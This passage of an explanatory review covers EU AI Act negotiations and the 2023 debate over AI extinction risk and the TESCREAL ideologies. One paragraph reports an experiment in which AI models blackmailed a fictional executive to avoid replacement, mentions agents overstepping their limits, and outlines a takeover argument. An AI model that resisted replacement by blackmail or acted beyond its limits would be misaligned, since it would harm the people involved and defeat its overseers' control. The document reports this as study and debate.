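The final Act has such a filter. A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document the decision and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption. Dunlop's worry was well founded, but the exemption is narrower than the ones he described.

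Dunlop mainly asked for a central EU office, because national regulators had enforced the EU's data protection law unevenly and smaller countries lacked technical experts. The Commission set up an AI Office in 2024. The Act also gives people two rights he wanted, to complain to a regulator and, in some cases, to have a decision explained. He had expected a companion law on liability for harm from AI to add to these protections, but the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

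### The dispute over foundation models

The original proposal had no rules specifically for foundation models. Dunlop said the Commission had expected to regulate them through the companies that used them for high-risk purposes. But a start-up that builds a product on another company's model may not have access to the training data, and so cannot show that the data meet the rules. Negotiators therefore looked for ways to divide the duties between the model's developer and the businesses that use it.

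Miller's report of 31 October wrongly said that the trilogue negotiations had "apparently wrapped" the week before. Negotiators had met on 24 October, made some progress and agreed to meet again on 6 December, according to *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, a report by the Brussels news service Agence Europe.

The outlet published a much more detailed account on 29 November, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Benedikt Kohn, an associate at the law firm Taylor Wessing, and Lennart van Neerven, a paralegal there, updated an article from the firm's website, *AI Act at risk* (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Their piece was legal analysis rather than a campaigning essay, and it used a sequence of drafts and meetings as evidence.

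In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models, whatever their use. In October the negotiators moved towards tiers, with more duties for the most powerful models. The Council's draft of 5 November would have required every provider to supply technical documentation and proof that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful", while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

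On 9 November France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models and proposed a code of conduct instead. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven attributed the reversal to pressure from national AI companies, above all Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals. Time was also short, since Europe would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. They warned that the dispute could delay the Act or even prevent its passage, but said the outcome was hard to predict.

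The negotiators reached a deal nine days later. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Luca Bertuzzi the next day for *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, an episode published on 10 December. Bertuzzi, technology editor of the news site Euractiv, had followed the Act since 2021 and thought it had come very close to failing over foundation models. He supported Kohn and van Neerven's explanation, and said a co-founder of Mistral was a former French state secretary with direct access to President Macron. He considered national governments the biggest lobbyists in Brussels, and thought the most powerful way for a company to lobby was to shape its government's position. He also said large technology companies had such a bad reputation there that their opposition tended to unite politicians against them.

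The compromise set rules for all general-purpose models and extra rules for those that pose a systemic risk. *The AI Act is coming*, from another law firm, Hogan Lovells, also credits the tiers with breaking the deadlock. Kohn and van Neerven had been right to single out the Commission's compromise text of 19 November, which combined tiers, codes of practice and computing power as a first measure of systemic risk. The final Act uses all three. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. It also provides for fines, which the November text had not mentioned.

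### Police and biometric identification

Exceptions for police and national security had also held up the final talks. EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) named them as one of two major obstacles, particularly exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Such surveillance identifies people at a distance as they pass a camera, usually by their faces. Parliament wanted broad bans, while governments wanted to keep the technology available for fighting terrorism and other serious crimes.

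Bertuzzi reported that police would be able to use it only in narrow circumstances, such as preventing an attack, finding a kidnapping victim or identifying a murder suspect. Parliament had also won bans on scraping the internet to build databases of faces and on using personal traits to predict that individuals will commit crimes. The ban on emotion recognition covered workplaces and schools but not the police. Police and migration agencies would register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

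He expected similar conditions for searches of recorded footage. Without them, he said, police could wait a minute, run the recording through the same software and avoid the safeguards. But he stressed that the deal was provisional and that some articles had no agreed text. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net later complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that negotiators had "gutted" the limits on retrospective searches in technical talks after the deal. The final Act left part of the gap Bertuzzi had worried about. It treats retrospective searches as high-risk and generally requires authorisation when police are looking for a particular suspect, but it does not ban them as it does most real-time identification.

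### From the deal to the law

Bertuzzi thought that France and Germany might still speak out against the deal but would not vote against it. Member states endorsed it unanimously in February 2024, and Smuha and Yeung write in *The European Union's AI Act* that the EU formally adopted the Act that spring. It entered into force on 1 August, a few months later than Bertuzzi had expected. He had warned that the fines might change, and the highest rose from 6.5 to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. He called the alternative figure of €35 million a minimum, but under the Act the maximum fine for most companies is the larger of the two amounts.

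The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Bertuzzi had correctly expected most of the other rules to follow in 2026, and the adopted Act set the date at 2 August. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Bertuzzi had said in 2023 that those standards would play a big role.

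## What did its essays say about extinction risk and the TESCREAL ideologies?

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals made human extinction from AI a subject for newspapers and governments. Jenna Burrell and Emily Tucker responded in Tech Policy Press that June. Both thought the alarm distracted people from existing problems and served AI companies' interests. That year Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, instead traced both the alarm and the ambition to build AGI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The outlet discussed these ideologies at length in a May 2024 podcast.

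### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first appeal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also whether machines should spread propaganda and take over people's jobs. It called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks and legal liability for harm caused by AI. By 5 May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Gary Marcus.

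The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Researchers cited in the letter soon attacked it, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Hendrix wrote Tech Policy Press's own news story, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, which reported that the institute had removed several false signatures, including one in Sam Altman's name. The name of a film character, "John Wick", was still on the list.

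The second appeal came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit. Its 22-word statement said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to warn about AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date, probability or remedy. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

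### Burrell on a danger that is always ahead

A week later the outlet published Burrell's (2023) essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, which became its third most read piece of the year. Burrell was research director at Data & Society, a New York research institute.

Burrell started from a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell on what they called the "proximate future". Dourish and Bell noticed that technologists like to talk about a future that is about to arrive, which distracts everyone from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it. In 2010 technologists were promising a future of convenience. Burrell thought that the prospect of extinction worked in the same way. It creates urgency, but nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. Meanwhile, bias in facial recognition, violations of privacy and the exploitation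 of the workers who help build AI get less attention, although people could address them now.

Burrell also thought this was convenient for the industry. Altman signed the statement soon after suggesting that EU regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Those rules dealt with present concerns such as copyright, privacy and policing. Burrell also pointed to bad predictions by people who were now issuing warnings. Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, but there was a serious shortage of them. Musk had said self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers, but a whistleblower's documents showed that Tesla's system still had safety problems.

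These two examples count against Burrell's claim that talk of the future cannot be disproved, because Hinton and Musk made predictions specific enough to be wrong. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals were still competing for them in 2025. Musk was wrong about the timing, although Waymo was running driverless taxis in several US cities by 2025. The extinction statement, however, has no date, so no number of uneventful years can refute it.

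The reasons for believing that AI poses an extinction risk can be tested, however. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had signed the pause letter, set them out as a short argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Its premises are that a machine could far exceed people in the abilities needed to take over the world, that developers could build one fairly soon, and that its goals may conflict with human welfare unless developers take great care. The argument would look much weaker if AI had stopped improving after GPT-4, or if more capable models had reliably done what their developers wanted.

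Neither happened. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has advanced a long way since. In June 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which models from several companies, including its own, sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The experiment was contrived, but by late 2026 developers had also disclosed cases of agents overstepping their limits outside fictional settings. This doesn't prove that AI will cause extinction, but it makes the danger less speculative than Burrell suggested in 2023.

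Burrell's advice to check old predictions is still good, but it applies to cautious forecasts too. Häggström notes that the most respected estimate in 2020 put the decisive advance in AI about 30 years away. By 2024, many experts expected it within 10 years.

### Tucker on what chatbots are for

Tucker, the Georgetown lawyer whose center had stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" in 2022, was more interested in how companies would make money. In *Our Future Inside The Fifth Column*, published on 14 June, Tucker (2023) asked why a company would want a machine that people mistake for a human. Companies do not have to explain their plans, so Tucker offered "educated guesses" about three aims.

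One was advertising. A person who tells a chatbot why they need a hammer may reveal far more than the few words they would type into Google, such as that they have moved to a new city, damaged a chair and lost a toolbox, and advertisers can use all of it. A chatbot that is fun to talk to, or that professes love, keeps people talking.

Another aim was monopoly. If hospitals replaced administrators with algorithms and used chatbots to deal with patients, fewer and fewer people would know how to do the work. The hospitals then could not leave their supplier, even if it raised prices or made the product worse. Tucker expected the same in schools, transport and the media. This would lead to the last aim, political power, because governments would find it very hard to restrain companies that ran essential services. Tucker thought Congress would probably act too late.

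Tucker argued that talk of doom helps to sell AI. Altman told ABC News that "people should be happy that we are a little bit scared of this". Tucker compared him to a chemicals manufacturer who wants praise for knowing that a product is toxic, and called the remark "sales rhetoric" for rich buyers who want something that powerful. Tucker saw the pause letter as an attempt to forestall criticism from anyone the companies had not already won over. In Tucker's opinion, the real threats had "absolutely nothing to do with smarter-than-human computers".

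Tucker was right to expect advertising. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Tucker's explanation of the pause letter is less convincing, because a pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model, and Altman's signature was fake. Tucker complained that few news outlets had mentioned the millions that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had given to the institute behind the letter. (Tech Policy Press later corrected the essay's description of his support.) But Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023, so if he had a commercial motive, it was probably to slow OpenAI down.

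A commercial motive would not show that the warning is false, either. Some signatories had something to sell, but Bengio and Russell were academics, and people at the eighth Insight Forum quickly rejected the idea that the alarm was only a ploy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) accept in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the story of existential risk is useful to companies, but they treat this as a complication in the debate rather than a way to settle it.

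### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Burrell and Tucker both assumed that attention to extinction comes at the expense of present harms. Many critics argued this in 2023. Hanna and Bender did so that August in *Scientific American*, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Hanna, 2023), a week after they published a popular essay in Tech Policy Press on harm to consumers and workers.

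Häggström points out that warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase attention to bias. If people have a fixed amount of attention for AI, any they give to extinction leaves less for bias. But the warnings might also make people take AI more seriously in general, and some of that extra attention could go to bias. Häggström found two early attempts to measure this.

In one, Grunewald looked at what happened after the two appeals. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Google searches for most of the present harms and their critics held steady or rose, and several prominent critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. But three of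 the British safety summit's four discussions of risk were on subjects connected with extinction. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction, considered each kind of evidence weak on its own. ChatGPT made all AI topics more popular that year, so critics might have gained even more attention without the appeals.

The other study, by Friedrich, was an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on present harms. This avoids the problem of ChatGPT's popularity, but it measures what people say they support, which may not show how senators would divide their limited time.

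Tech Policy Press's own record of the Senate shows that only one of the nine Insight Forums was about doomsday scenarios. Congress had failed to pass a privacy law for years before anyone there discussed p(doom). Hendrix had grounds to complain about the lack of a law, but the evidence does not suggest that fear of extinction caused it.

The two sides also want many of the same things. Bristow and colleagues found that both distrust companies to regulate themselves, support stronger rules and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. Many of the pause letter's critics would have welcomed its requests for audits and liability. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They also differ in their values. People who focus on extinction tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while their critics give priority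 to people who are already disadvantaged.

Some groups now address both present and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch is a European advocacy group that works mainly on present and near-future problems. Its position paper *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making AGI the sole focus.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Journalists were already linking the pause letter to a philosophy in March 2023. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described its argument as roughly that of "longtermist" critics of AI such as Musk. Gebru and Torres put longtermism together with six other movements and took the initials. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, gives short definitions:

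- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live indefinitely.
- **Extropianism** is the belief that humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- **Cosmism** means nearly the same as extropianism.
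- **Rationalism** here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning and decisions.
- **Effective altruism** is a community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** is the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and transhumanists want to improve people with technology. One direct link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and later led Britain's Eugenics Society. DAIR also claims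 that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that the movement uses the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

The historical link is easier to establish than the claim about present attitudes. Huxley's career is not evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI thinks about race or disability. Eugenics laws also forced people to be sterilised, while most transhumanists want enhancement to be voluntary. Torres answers that AGI would impose one group's future on everybody. Writers still make the comparison. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) recommended a book on AI and the legacy of eugenics as a "reality check".

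The acronym spread before Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres (2023) explained it in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in the magazine *Truthdig* on 15 June 2023. By then, Gebru was using it often on social media and the *Financial Times* had used it too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

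Torres's essay came out a day after Tucker's, but neither Tucker nor Burrell used the acronym TESCREAL. Hendrix came close to the subject that July in a signed opinion piece, *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2023). Hendrix attacked billionaires' power over ideas of the future and argued for more room for Afrofuturism, feminist futures and other alternatives to the visions of Andreessen and Altman, but did not mention TESCREAL or extinction. Hendrix had used the same title for a podcast in June 2022, so this interest began before ChatGPT.

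Tucker and Torres also explained the companies' behavior differently. Tucker attributed it to profit and power. Torres thought profit was at most half the explanation, because the founders of the leading AI companies wanted to build AGI before there was much money in it.

### The podcast with Torres

On 5 May 2024 the outlet published *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an episode in which Hendrix (2024) interviewed four contributors to a special issue of *First Monday* that included the TESCREAL paper. The four were Torres, Burrell, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society and Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles.

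Torres, who had spent ten years in the movement, argued that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. Two of DeepMind's founders had a long history in the movement, and effective altruism and transhumanism had influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. Torres acknowledged that many people at these companies reject the ideologies or have never heard of them. Torres also warned listeners that some transhumanists use the word "extinction" differently. These transhumanists count posthuman descendants as part of humanity, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call "human extinction". Torres therefore called them "pro-extinctionists" in the ordinary sense of the word.

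Metcalf went further and said that for this community "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". That is not what most people who signed the May statement meant, and it doesn't match Brennan's account, in which the term covers extinction and permanently worse futures such as a worldwide dictatorship. Metcalf also said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and he wanted the government to fund research on how AI affects society.

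Burrell, who edited the issue with Metcalf, preferred ordinary engineering to a competing grand vision. In ordinary engineering, people build a tool for a particular problem, such as diagnosing a disease, so they can understand and control it. She also warned policymakers against leaving decisions to people with technical degrees, and mentioned that she had one herself.

Ahmed had studied the AI safety community since 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it. Some computer scientists had taken grants without looking into the ideas behind them, and Ahmed had seen people in online forums advise each other to play down their links to effective altruism. Ahmed wanted disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research, and thought governments were wasting time on speculative dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons, since instructions for making bioweapons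 had been online for decades. That argument assumes that AI adds little to what people can already find and understand, which is harder to believe as models improve.

Hendrix mostly asked open questions, including what a genuine pluralism of ideas about AI would look like, and sometimes signalled agreement. He called the choice between criticising technology and having its benefits a false one, and he brought up Schumer's question about p(doom). He ended by thanking the "four legacy humans", a joke about a term that Torres had attributed to transhumanists. Nobody on the programme defended the movements they discussed.

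### Objections to the bundle

Brennan's essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, and offers some of that missing defence. It grants that the term can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

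Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as if they shared all their beliefs. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Torres also says that many employees reject the ideologies, which makes Brennan's objection more plausible. Torres's thesis better explains why a few founders started their companies than why any particular person fears extinction.

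Torres also argues that longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who may never exist. Brennan replies that most longtermists refuse to follow such thought experiments to their conclusions, and that large funders in effective altruism support both present and future causes. People who expect AI to cause extinction within thirty years also don't need to care about the distant future to be worried, because they may die themselves. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The essay answers the charge against longtermism well, but it doesn't address the claim about eugenics. It also discusses Torres's opposition to economic growth at length, which has little bearing on whether the seven movements belong together.

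### Did the outlet publish the other side?

None of the 25 titles in the year-end list by Hendrix and colleagues defends concern about extinction. Burrell's essay is third, Hanna and Bender's is sixth and Hendrix's opinion piece is tenth. The outlet may still have run an essay defending that concern, because titles can be misleading and the list covers only part of what it published that year, when more than 200 people contributed.

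The outlet's reporting included the case for concern. Hendrix covered the pause letter as news, the May hearing transcript included Altman's and Marcus's proposals, and Miller's account of the eighth forum quoted Russell and Malo Bourgon at length. But these pieces reported what people had said elsewhere, while Burrell and Tucker had whole essays to develop their arguments. Those arguments reached many more of the outlet's readers than a footnote in the pause letter would have.

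The outlet later published a broader criticism of hype by one of its fellows. In *Future Fatigue*, Salvaggio (2025) criticises utopian and dystopian predictions as substitutes for political work. He also criticises opponents of AI who want to abolish it or who count on a market crash to get rid of it. Salvaggio thinks both groups of opponents share the industry's loss of faith in democracy, and mentions useful applications of AI such as predicting wildfires and keeping ships away from whales.

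Salvaggio still described AI as a way of processing information that can follow orders, and thought any dystopia would come from people failing to recognise its limits. This view was common among the outlet's critics of hype in 2023, but it has aged less well than their warnings about who owns the technology, because it assumes that AI can do little.
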